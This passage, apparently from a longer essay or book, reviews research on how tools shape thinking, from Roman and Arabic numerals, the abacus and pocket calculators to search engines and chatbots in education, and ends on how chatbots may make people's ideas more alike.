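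The arrival of television gave researchers better comparisons. In the 1970s a team led by the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams studied a Canadian town that was about to receive its first channel. Children there thought of more uses for everyday objects than children in two similar towns that already had television. Two years later the difference had disappeared, though this was only one town. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) used differences in when television reached American cities to estimate its effect on test scores from 1965. An extra year of television before school was associated with a tiny gain of about 0.02 standard deviations, and they could rule out all but very small losses. Both studies concern the skill claim. Neither measured whether viewers reason less sequentially than readers, as McLuhan's theory implies, and secondary orality is too vague an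 idea to yield a clear prediction.

Postman's claim about public conversation has some support. Daniel Hallin (1992) timed how long American network news let presidential candidates speak without interruption, and found that the average fell from about 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988. But the medium alone cannot explain the fall, since Americans were watching television in both years. Hallin looked for causes in what changed between those years, including how journalists edited the news and how campaigns learned to supply it.

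## Numerals, the abacus and the pocket calculator

A written calculation consists of small operations, and we can ask of each one whether the person or the notation does it. We can therefore list the mental steps that the notation takes over. People who argue about print and television rarely make such a list.

### 48 times 27

People who learned long multiplication at school work out 48 times 27 by splitting 27 into 20 and 7. Forty-eight times 20 is 960, 48 times 7 is 336, and together they make 1,296.

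We can also solve the problem in Roman numerals. *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, by De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, compares the Greek and Arabic systems with an older Roman spelling that writes nine as VIIII. On the same pattern forty is XXXX, so the problem is XXXXVIII times XXVII. Multiplying by X turns every I into an X, every V into an L and every X into a C, which gives CCCCLXXX. XXVII has two Xs, so we write that down twice. Multiplying by V gives CCXXXX, and multiplying by II gives LXXXXVI. Together these make ten Cs, three Ls, fourteen Xs, a V and an I. Ten of the Xs make two Ls, four of the Ls make two Cs, and ten of the Cs make an M, leaving MCCLXXXXVI. The method needs hardly any multiplication table, but it takes a lot of copying, counting and exchanging.

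Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, worked out which parts of a multiplication the notation does for its user. They divided the multiplication of one digit by another into five steps. In 48 × 27, for example, multiplying the 4 by the 2 means multiplying 40 by 20. The person finds the exponent of ten for each digit's place (1 for both), adds the exponents (2), finds the value of each digit (4 and 2), multiplies the values (8), and combines that product with the power of ten (8 × 10² = 800).

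With Arabic numerals, a person doing the steps that deal with powers can see each digit's power from its position and does not have to remember it. The other two steps happen in the head, because the shape "4" does not show how many it stands for, and the product of 4 and 2 comes from a memorized table. The Greeks used letters as numerals. Four was δ, two was β and eight was η, but 40 was μ, 20 was κ and 800 was ω. Because μ and κ do not look related to δ and β, a Greek had to do all five steps mentally.

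Zhang and Norman derived this from the structure of the notations and did not time anyone calculating in them. Under their scheme, every notation also has a drawback. Egyptian scribes wrote four as four strokes, so the value was visible, but they had to know which power of ten each symbol stood for. As with Norman's number game, the notation leaves the problem the same and changes what its user has to do. The gain is an effect *with* the tool, since someone who multiplies easily on paper may still struggle to do it without paper.

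### What the Florentine bankers forbade

Medieval Europeans rarely calculated with Roman numerals in this way. Durham (1992), in *The Introduction of "Arabic" Numerals in European Accounting*, explains that clerks recorded numbers in Roman numerals but did the arithmetic with counters on a table ruled with lines for units, tens, hundreds and so on. To add 960 and 336, a clerk put nine counters and then three more on the hundreds line, then carried by removing ten of the twelve and putting one on the thousands line. So people who wrote in Roman numerals already used place value when they calculated, though not when they recorded the results.

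The new numerals, which Indian mathematicians had developed and which reached Europe through the Arab world, let people calculate and keep a record in the same notation. According to *Figuring Out* (Danna, 2021), they removed the need for a separate device, let a person check a sum without repeating it, and came with a standard way to write fractions. Fractions mattered to Italian merchants because the profit on an exchange could be smaller than the error from rounding. One problem in a Florentine manual of about 1339 concerns silver that costs 75 soldi a mark in Avignon. A mark is eight ounces, but the Avignon mark weighs 8¼ ounces in Genoa. To break even in Genoa, the merchant multiplies 75 by 8 and divides by 8¼, which gives a price of 72 soldi, 8 denari and 8/11 of a denaro a mark.

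Merchants therefore had a reason to learn written arithmetic, and from the late thirteenth century Italian cities had schools, independent of the universities, that taught it to children of about eleven to thirteen. Danna counts more than 70 masters in over 20 such schools in Florence, and has traced 1,280 manuals of practical arithmetic written or printed in Europe by 1600. England was late to publish such manuals. One reason, according to *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals*, the Asian Review of Books' review of Danna's later book, is that England had a single silver coinage and so less need to convert money.

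The change still took centuries. *Why Learning Numbers Was So Hard in Medieval Europe* (2016) reports that John Crossley looked at 1,398 manuscripts and found the new numerals in 7 percent of those from the thirteenth century, 17 percent from the fourteenth and 47 percent from the fifteenth. Durham says they became standard in account books only in the late sixteenth century. In the meantime, merchants switched between methods as it suited them. *Chiffres arabes et logiques administratives* (Conti, 2023) studied sixty financial registers from Bologna and found both notations in use, sometimes on one page. In 1365 a notary wrote sums in Roman numerals but put a zero in any empty column for pounds, shillings or pence, so that nobody adding up on the abacus could mistake the column. Officials tended to use the new numerals in working notebooks and Roman ones in registers for the archive.

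In 1299 the Florentine guild of moneychangers ordered that no member should write in his account book "per abbacum". In Italy at the time, *abbaco* usually meant written calculation with the new numerals, not a counting device. Members were to write amounts openly and in full, in letters. Popular histories often cite the rule as proof that the authorities resisted the new arithmetic, but Biggs (2008) notes in *Mathematics of Currency and Exchange* that it covered records and left bankers free to calculate as they liked. Biggs adds that by 1345 a chronicler was reporting more than a thousand children learning arithmetic in Florence. Modern writers often explain the rule by saying that digits were easy to forge. They may have been, but the guild did not give that reason.

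*The Algorists vs. the Abacists* presents the Florentine rule as part of "an ancient controversy on the use of calculators", along with a 1348 order requiring booksellers in Padua to mark prices in clear letters, not figures. Both rules concern how to write numbers that other people have to read. Neither resembles the complaint of Plato's king, and there is no good record of a quarrel between abacists and algorists.

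Some historians have made larger claims for Hindu-Arabic numerals. The German economist Werner Sombart tied them to double-entry bookkeeping and the rational outlook of capitalism, but Durham answers that double-entry accounts in Roman numerals are easy to find. The Asian Review of Books credits the numerals with bringing the Industrial Revolution to Europe and not to China. That is hard to reconcile with Danna's finding that England, where the revolution began, was among the last countries in western Europe to adopt them. The better-supported conclusion is that written arithmetic made some commercial calculations practical, and that merchants, who paid for the schools, made it a skill worth learning.

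### An abacus with no beads

Many children in Asia still learn the abacus, and some eventually calculate without it. Each column of the Japanese version has one bead worth five and four worth one. Pupils first move real beads, then imagine moving them, often twitching their fingers as they do. Experts in this skill, called mental abacus, can add long lists of numbers in seconds.

It was not obvious how anyone could calculate on an imagined abacus, because people can keep only three or four objects in mind at once and an abacus showing a long number has many more beads than that. Michael Frank and David Barner tested trained children in India for *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012). They concluded that the children store the abacus as a series of columns, each held as one object with its own arrangement of beads. Other research suggests that users can manage only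 three or four columns at a time. Frank and Barner also had people process speech while they calculated. This disrupted untrained people far more than it did the trained children, who were evidently not calculating in words.

This is the clearest case so far of what Vygotsky called ingrowing, and of an effect *of* a tool, because the device's layout still governs how the person works after the device is gone. It also meets part of the test for a new kind of thinking, because the steps are structured differently from those of someone who recites sums in words. But other people can reach the same answers with pencil and paper, or more slowly in their heads.

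The skill seems to carry over little to other abilities. In 1983 the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Keiko Osawa tested three top mental calculators, who could repeat long strings of digits but had ordinary memories for letters and the names of fruit. Scribner and Cole had found a similarly narrow gain among Qur'anic students.

Abacus experts may have been unusual before they trained, so trials that assign children to training at random are more informative. In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, Barner, Alvarez and Sullivan (2016) followed 204 Indian primary-school children for three years. Some learned mental abacus, and the rest spent the same amount of extra time on ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory did not improve. The children who gained most had started with good spatial memory. The researchers told *The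 Psychologist* that the method would probably give "some children a measurable advantage" by building on abilities they already had.

In *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction*, Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues (2018) tested a year of mental abacus lessons with six- to eight-year-olds in American classrooms. The children gained no significant advantage in calculation or general mental abilities, and the researchers advised caution about short courses.

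Chinese researchers are more hopeful. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2015), in *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities*, randomly assigned 70 seven-year-olds to two hours of abacus training a week or to none. The trained children later did better at mathematics and responded faster on a test that required switching between tasks, although switching slowed them as much as it slowed the others. Wang (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Abacus Training on Cognitive Functions*, concludes that training also has the potential to improve working memory. The Indian trial is stronger evidence on this point because its comparison group spent the extra hours on mathematics, which makes it easier to tell the effect of the abacus from that of more practice with numbers. On present evidence, several years of training make many children better at arithmetic, but the case for wider benefits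 is weak.

### Calculators in the classroom

A pocket calculator leaves no such trace, because its user never sees the steps. In the early 1970s a calculator cost more than a hundred dollars, but within a few years simple models sold for less than twenty. Teachers worried that pupils would stop learning arithmetic. In a 1975 survey by the journal *Mathematics Teacher*, 72 percent of respondents opposed giving every seventh-grader a calculator.

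The professional bodies were friendlier to calculators. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American association in the field, called for mathematics programs to take full advantage of calculators at all grades. Its 1989 standards went further, recommending that pupils always have a suitable calculator and that teachers spend less time on long division and other complicated paper-and-pencil work. The council still wanted pupils to learn some written methods. In Britain, a government committee chaired by Wilfred Cockcroft reported in 1982 that there was strong evidence that calculators had not harmed basic computation.

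The best-known evidence in the debate over calculators is Hembree and Dessart's (1986) meta-analysis, which put the results of 79 research reports on one scale. Most of the pupils studied had used calculators alongside their ordinary lessons. They scored much higher when they could also use calculators in the test. On paper-and-pencil tests, average pupils who had used calculators did better than those who had not, in both exercises and problem solving, in every grade except the fourth. Among fourth-graders, who are nine or ten, sustained calculator use was associated with worse basic skills, perhaps because American children of that age are usually practising long multiplication and division.

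Ellington (2003) repeated the review with 54 later studies. Pupils improved in both computation and problem solving when calculators were part of the teaching and of the test. When the test excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no case in which calculators had held back the development of mathematical skills. Both reviews found that pupils who used calculators had better attitudes to mathematics.

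These findings are reassuring about adding calculators while teachers continue to teach arithmetic, but they provide much less evidence about dropping arithmetic. In 2008 the US government's National Mathematics Advisory Panel found only eleven studies that met its standards, and just one was less than twenty years old. The studies showed that calculators had little or no effect on calculation or problem solving over periods of up to a year. The panel still warned that calculators could harm fluency if they got in the way of practice.

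An English project of the late 1980s, led by Hilary Shuard, came closer to testing the more radical arrangement. Its primary schools let children use a calculator whenever they chose and did not teach the standard written methods. Kenneth Ruthven later compared older pupils from these schools with pupils from similar schools, and found that the project pupils were more likely to calculate in their heads. So at least some children put the effort they would have spent on column arithmetic into mental arithmetic. But the project schools had enthusiastic teachers and outside support, and other schools might not have had the same result.

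Examination boards and education ministries had to decide what pupils should be able to do by hand, because research had not settled the question, and they decided differently. The College Board, which runs the SAT, the American college admission test, first allowed calculators in 1994. In 2016 it added a section without them, but the later digital version dropped that section and included a graphing calculator. England removed calculators from its national mathematics tests for eleven-year-olds in 2014. Singapore, whose pupils regularly come near the top of international comparisons, had let twelve-year-olds use them in one of their two mathematics papers since 2009. Each decision gave schools a reason to practise particular skills, but none followed from new evidence about whether those skills were worth having.

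### The price of onions

Schools can also overlook arithmetic that children already know. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann described five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked a twelve-year-old, who was selling coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, how much ten would cost. The child knew that three cost 105, added another three to make 210 and another three to make 315, then added one more to reach 350. Someone thinking in written digits would put a zero on the end of 35, but the child was reckoning aloud in coconuts and money. The five vendors got 98 percent of such questions right on the street, but only 37 percent when the researchers gave them similar sums without any context.

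Five children is a small sample. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues tested the same idea with 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Research assistants bought unusual quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 rupees a kilo, then paid with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 and 21, add them to make 37, and hand back 163 rupees. Nearly all the children could do such calculations. They also managed imaginary sales and spoken problems about concrete things, but failed at equally hard or easier problems in the abstract form that schools use.

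Banerjee and colleagues found that the children had not memorized their prices or received help from adults, and that neither nerves nor a lack of reward explained the gap. They also gave the tests to 471 pupils from nearby schools who had never sold anything. These pupils did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1 percent could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. The pupils' written methods were so slow and laborious that they would have been little use in a shop or in more advanced mathematics.

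So neither group's skill transferred to the other's task, which fits what Scribner and Cole found about literacy. The result also complicates Zhang and Norman's analysis, because place value puts some of the steps on the page only for a reader who understands what the positions mean. Children who can calculate but have not learned this must work out the notation as well. A school that tests only written sums will record the market children as bad at arithmetic, although they do it for a living.

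### Is a chatbot like a calculator?

A calculator takes over less of a pupil's work than a chatbot does. This weakens the argument, often made by people who want chatbots in schools, that teachers also feared the calculator and mathematics education survived. A pupil who uses a calculator to work out the change for the potatoes and onions still has to decide to multiply 0.8 by 20 and 1.4 by 15, add the results, and subtract the total from 200. With a chatbot, the pupil can type in the customer's request as it stands and receive the plan, the working and the answer, 163 rupees.

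The gains in problem solving that Hembree and Dessart found may well have depended on that division of labor. Calculators saved pupils time on computation, which they could spend on deciding what to compute. A chatbot can make that decision too, so we cannot infer from the calculator studies what happens to pupils who let it. The difference is one of degree, however, because tools had begun to take over some of this work before chatbots arrived. Some phone apps solve an equation from a photograph, and a pupil with a graphing calculator can solve many equations by plotting them.

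It was also fairly easy for an examination board to separate written computation from the rest of mathematics and test it in its own paper. A chatbot can read the question, choose a method and explain the answer, and these skills together make up most of what a mathematics examination is meant to measure.

The calculator precedent is mainly useful as a guide to what researchers should test. The effects of calculators depended on the pupil's age, whether calculators supplemented or replaced ordinary teaching, and whether pupils could use them in the test. All three conditions also apply to chatbots. Calculator research, however, could proceed slowly. Hembree and Dessart published more than a decade after cheap calculators appeared, and in 2008 the American panel still relied mainly on studies from the 1980s or earlier. The age of those studies mattered less than it might have, because calculators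 did the same job in 2008 as in 1980. A chatbot may be replaced by a more capable one before a year-long trial ends.

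## Search engines, chatbots and the individual thinker

Before chatbots, critics who worried about technology's effect on the mind focused mainly on search engines. Their best-known evidence came from the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues, who in 2011 published four experiments on what became known as the Google effect. In one, volunteers typed forty trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain," into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled about 30 percent, while the others recalled about 20 percent. In another experiment, people recalled which folder held a statement more often than the statement itself, though the question about folders gave them a cue.

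The failure to replicate concerns a different experiment, which tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet at once. Volunteers answered trivia questions and then named the colors in which words were shown. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colors of words such as "Google" than of other words, as if the meaning had distracted them. In 2018 an international team repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, including this one. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a register of replications, lists this replication as a failure, even after the team pooled two rounds of data.

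Sparrow objected that the team had shown each word several times, changed a memory task that ran alongside the color naming, and kept computer terms from 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, repeated the test with new words and a procedure closer to the original. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took 821 milliseconds to name the color of computer words and 825 for other words.

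The failure encouraged sceptics, and McGill University's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* is a good example of their case. But the 2018 team did not repeat the experiment with saved and erased statements, whose result is modest and plausible. People who expect to be able to look something up put less effort into remembering it, which is called cognitive offloading. This doesn't show that their memories had become weaker, since volunteers remembered more when they thought they would have to. A single session cannot test the prediction of Plato's king that memory would decay from disuse.

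Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that people who already know more are less susceptible to the effects of searching on memory. KQED's *Recent Studies on the Google Effect* describes research in which people remembered more if they tried to answer a question before searching for it, even when they did not know the answer, though four out of five preferred to search first.

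### Writing to find out what you think

A search engine can find articles, but a student writing an essay must still decide what to say. A chatbot can decide that for the student. Many writers believe leaving this decision to a chatbot is a greater loss than it sounds, because they discover their own views by writing them down. The American essayist Joan Didion said in 1976, "I write entirely to find out what I'm thinking".

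The psychologists Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave this idea a more precise form in the 1980s. *AI in the Writing Process* (Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their theory. Novices tend to practise "knowledge telling", in which they write down whatever they remember about a topic. Skilled writers practise "knowledge transforming", in which they move between working out what is true and working out how to put it to a reader, and difficulty with one changes their answer to the other. Suppose a student believes that advertisements inform people and sets out to argue it. The argument needs an example, but every advertisement that comes to mind is also misleading, so the student weakens the claim.

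There is some evidence that this happens. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist David Galbraith asked people to list their ideas on a subject before and after writing about it. Whether they produced more new ideas after drafting an essay or after making notes depended on how much they habitually adjusted themselves to an audience. In 2020 Steve Graham and colleagues combined 56 experiments in schools and found that writing about science, social studies or mathematics improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but useful amount.

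Writing helps people think and learn, though not everyone in the same way. The evidence doesn't show that only writing has this benefit. Socrates preferred conversation, and the Somali poets whom Finnegan described revised their work without writing. What people lose when a chatbot drafts for them therefore depends on whether they do the same mental work in another way, for example by arguing with the draft.

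### Performance with the chatbot

People usually produce better work with a chatbot than without one. A 2025 meta-analysis by Ruiqi Deng and colleagues combined 69 studies of ChatGPT in education and found that academic performance improved by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, which would be a very large effect for a teaching method. Joshua Weidlich and colleagues criticized this kind of research, noting that many studies do not say clearly what the comparison group did and that students can produce better work without learning more.

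For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, in mathematics sessions that covered about 15 percent of the curriculum. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers. The rest had only their usual materials. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version solved 127 percent more.

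Siddiqui and colleagues asked 90 American undergraduates to write an essay on advertising from a set of documents, using an AI chat window, a writing tool with AI helpers for separate jobs such as planning and revising, or no AI. Students with the writing tool included more analysis than either of the other groups. On a seven-point scale, they rated their feeling of control at 6.6, against 5.8 for students without AI and 3.3 for those with the chat window. Overall essay grades varied too much within each group to show a difference between the three. The raters judged finished essays, so they could not always know whether a student or the AI had supplied the analysis.

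A chatbot can influence a text even when the writer types it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to write about an O. Henry short story. When people had a complete AI answer in front of them, their own answers became more similar to it in wording and tone.

In the most famous study of writing with AI, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) and estimated how closely the signals from different places were linked. The links were strongest in the people who wrote unaided and weakest in the ChatGPT users, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had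 used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and again showed weaker links in two frequency bands. The researchers called this lasting effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, found serious problems with the study. They calculated that it needed about 159 participants. Its researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data and did not clearly explain how they allowed for chance results. The fourth session repeated topics that participants had already written about, and nobody kept the same tool, so practice could explain some of the differences. The study's report also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in that session. People who used a search engine quoted as well as those who wrote unaided, which does not fit the idea that the debt grows with the amount of help.

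Given these criticisms, the fourth session, the only one that tested people after ChatGPT was taken away, is very weak evidence. The first three sessions are harder to dismiss, but they mostly confirm that people who let a machine write their sentences remember those sentences badly. The weaker links between brain areas may only mean that the task was easier, as a weaker response may in readers listening to speech. The researchers' website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* describes the findings as preliminary and lists the small, local group of participants as a limitation.

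### Performance after the chatbot is gone

When the Turkish pupils took an exam without AI after their practice sessions, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had one. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the tutoring version matched the pupils without AI, so their large advantage in practice disappeared. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the ordinary chatbot sometimes gave flawed answers, which pupils copied without understanding. How much pupils thought they had learned also did not match how well they did.

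Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for a similar effect in adults after only about ten minutes of use. In their first experiment, people solved twelve fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had been given each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy out 5/16. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. Those who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of them, compared with 74 percent for the others. They also skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent, though skipping earned them nothing.

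Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass that check without knowing any arithmetic. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a test of easy fractions given beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, with 168 people left in the analysis. Those who had used the assistant solved 76 percent of the final questions and skipped 8 percent, compared with 89 percent and 1 percent for those who had not.

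In the second experiment, 61 percent of those who had the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people with no assistant. How people used the assistant may have affected their scores, but they chose how to use it, so the difference may reflect who they were. The 37 who reported not using it at all solved 89 percent, much more than the group that never had it. Ignoring the assistant is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more capable or determined to start with.

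Professionals learning something new showed a larger gap. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a tool for Python programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Then everyone took a quiz without it. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The difference was greatest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes composing questions for the assistant.

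Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings showed that programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably why they became better at debugging. Among those with AI, four pasted in the code it wrote. They finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Four others kept asking the AI to find their mistakes. They were slow and averaged 24 percent. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. Two people had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants sorted themselves into them, as in Liu's experiment.

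In all these experiments, the group without AI spent the session practising, so the group with AI could have done worse because it missed that practice, without losing any ability it already had. Liu and colleagues do report one sign of decline. People who asked for answers solved 11 percentage points fewer of the final problems than of the easy ones at the start, while the group with no assistant held steady. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so a loss of patience is a better explanation than a loss of skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make a person's own effort feel slower and harder by comparison.

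There is evidence from medicine that AI makes people lose a skill they already had. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots, the doctors found growths in about 28 percent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found them in about 22 percent. This AI recognizes images rather than writing text, and a comparison of two periods can't rule out that other changes at the clinics caused the drop, but the result is worrying because the doctors had learned the skill long before.

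### Students who learned more

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI, even when they are tested without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a study of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont, who were randomly assigned to sessions that either allowed or banned AI. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without help. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored about 63 percent, and the rest scored 56 percent. A week later, the AI group still led by 54 percent to 50, and they also got higher marks on essays they then wrote without AI.

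This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the belief that writing is thinking, because the students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing, about 48 percent instead of 53, and more reading and searching. They still wrote, though, and most of them used ChatGPT mainly to explain things. The roughly 9 percent of AI users who had it do the work for them received higher marks on their first essays, but that advantage was gone a week later. This group probably had fewer than ten students, so the finding is only suggestive, though it agrees with the Turkish result.

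These experiments may disagree largely because their participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Shen and Tamkin paid the programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues told people that wrong answers carried no penalty. People who expect a test have more reason to ask a chatbot for an explanation than people who only want to finish, for whom the answer is enough.

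The students also had a fixed amount of time, so Contractor and Reyes measured how much they learned per minute. At home, a student can use the time saved to do something else. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an online tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Other things changed in those years, including schooling after the pandemic. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can make an hour of study more productive and also lead students to study for fewer hours.

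Results from workplaces are mixed as well. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Tankelevitch and colleagues report a similar pattern among students debugging code. Students who already understood the problem asked the AI specific questions and did better, while the others asked vague questions and followed its unproductive suggestions. But expertise does not always decide who benefits. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adults replied to a work email about a problem, some of them with AI, and then explained the problem's cause to an imaginary boss without AI. Contractor and Reyes report that adults with less education kept some of their gains from AI when working without it.

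### Chatbots that ask questions

If chatbots do harm by handing over answers, designers can build ones that withhold them. The tutoring version in the Turkish study avoided the loss caused by the ordinary chatbot but produced no gain. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues had Harvard physics students study at home with an AI tutor that revealed one step at a time. The students learned more, in less time, than when they covered similar material in a class built around group problem solving. They took the test right after the lesson, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered later. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues ran six weeks of after-school English sessions in which teachers guided pupils as they used a chatbot. The pupils' English improved by more than 0.2 standard deviations compared with pupils who had no sessions, though some of the gain may have come from the extra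 teaching.

A chatbot can also prompt people to write instead of writing for them. Actors in training often keep a diary in the voice of their character, but many give up because starting is hard after a long rehearsal. *Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) describes a tool called Actor's Note, which reads the script and asks the actor three questions a day but never drafts an entry. In a 14-day trial with 29 actors, each spent some days with the tool and some writing freely without it. They found the diary less of a burden and used a wider range of words when they had the questions. After they stopped using the tool, they tended to agree that they still recalled its style of question or asked themselves similar ones, with an average of 4.87 on a seven-point scale.

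That resembles Vygotsky's ingrowing, but the evidence is weaker than what he got from children's choice of picture cards, because it rests on the actors' own reports and the average is less than a point above the middle of the scale. Nobody tested whether the actors asked better questions or performed better than before.

Kang argues that designers should judge a tool for thought by how well people perform after it is taken away. This test makes sense for schools, where Liu and colleagues argue that children who never master fractions cannot go on to algebra. It also makes sense for professions that need people to notice when the machine is wrong, an argument Shen and Tamkin make about debugging. But it doesn't suit every tool, since a shopping list and Otto's notebook would both fail it. Whether a chatbot should pass depends on which skills people still need themselves, which the experiments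 cannot settle.

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, had undergraduates attempt problems with an AI before any teaching, a method that prepares people to notice what they do not know. The researchers then randomly assigned them to seven weeks of either recalling the material at intervals, on a fixed or adaptive schedule, or studying with AI however they liked. The students made early gains, but how long these lasted depended on how they practised afterwards.

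People may not choose the kind of help that teaches them most. Four out of five participants in the research on searching wanted to look up the answer before trying, although trying first helped them remember. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has little reason to make it less convenient than its rivals, but a school can choose a tutoring version for its pupils.

### Beyond a few weeks

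Most of these experiments measured people within minutes or days. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours, or whether it grows or fades with daily use. Surveys cover longer habits but cannot identify causes. In a survey of 666 people cited in *PAUSE*, those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. In another of 299 science and engineering students, cited in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), those who routinely relied on AI reported less reflection. AI may have made these people less reflective, or less reflective people may rely on it more.

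A long trial would need a group that does not use AI, and such groups are becoming hard to keep. In a pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced the figure to about 25 percent. They solved the problem by switching to another recruitment service and recording everyone's screen, but researchers could not record students' screens for a whole school year of homework.

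Companies that run chatbots can see how millions of people use them, but not what those people can do on their own. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Usage records show people using skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure skills as they form, but only in small groups. The Turkish experiment and the records from the tutoring system come closest to closing this gap, because both measured unaided skill among large numbers of students.

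The tools are also changing. Shen and Tamkin, Contractor and Reyes, and Kang all used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little instruction. People in their experiment at least had to read the task and work out what to ask.

The largest gap in this research concerns people who grow up with chatbots. Nearly everyone in these experiments learned to read, write and calculate before chatbots existed, and could fall back on those skills when the researchers took the AI away. A child who has a chatbot from the first year of school may never acquire some of these skills, or may acquire them in a different order. People who learned to read as children differ from those who learned as adults, which is a reason to expect that age matters here too. As of late 2026, the first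 children to start school after ChatGPT appeared are only about eight or nine.

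## Language models and how alike people write and think

The chatbot experiments described so far measured whether each person did better or worse. Such tests do not detect the variety a group can lose. If everyone asks the same chatbot for help, each person may hand in better work while their work becomes more alike. This is one form of homogenization, the narrowing of differences between people's language, ideas or ways of reasoning.

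### Ten ways to pay for a roof

Suppose ten villagers each propose an event to pay for a new roof on the village hall. Working alone, they think of ten different events, each with a 20 percent chance of raising the money. If the village tries them all, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Now suppose all ten ask a chatbot. Its ideas are better, each with a 30 percent chance of raising the money, but the villagers end up with only three different events. The chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

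None of the ten has a selfish reason to stop using the chatbot. If one person goes back to working alone and thinks of a fourth event, the village's chance rises to 73 percent, but that person's own event now has a 20 percent chance instead of 30. But if the chatbot had led the ten to seven different events, the village's chance would have been 92 percent, higher than without it. Whether the chatbot helps the village depends on how much variety falls compared with how much each idea improves.

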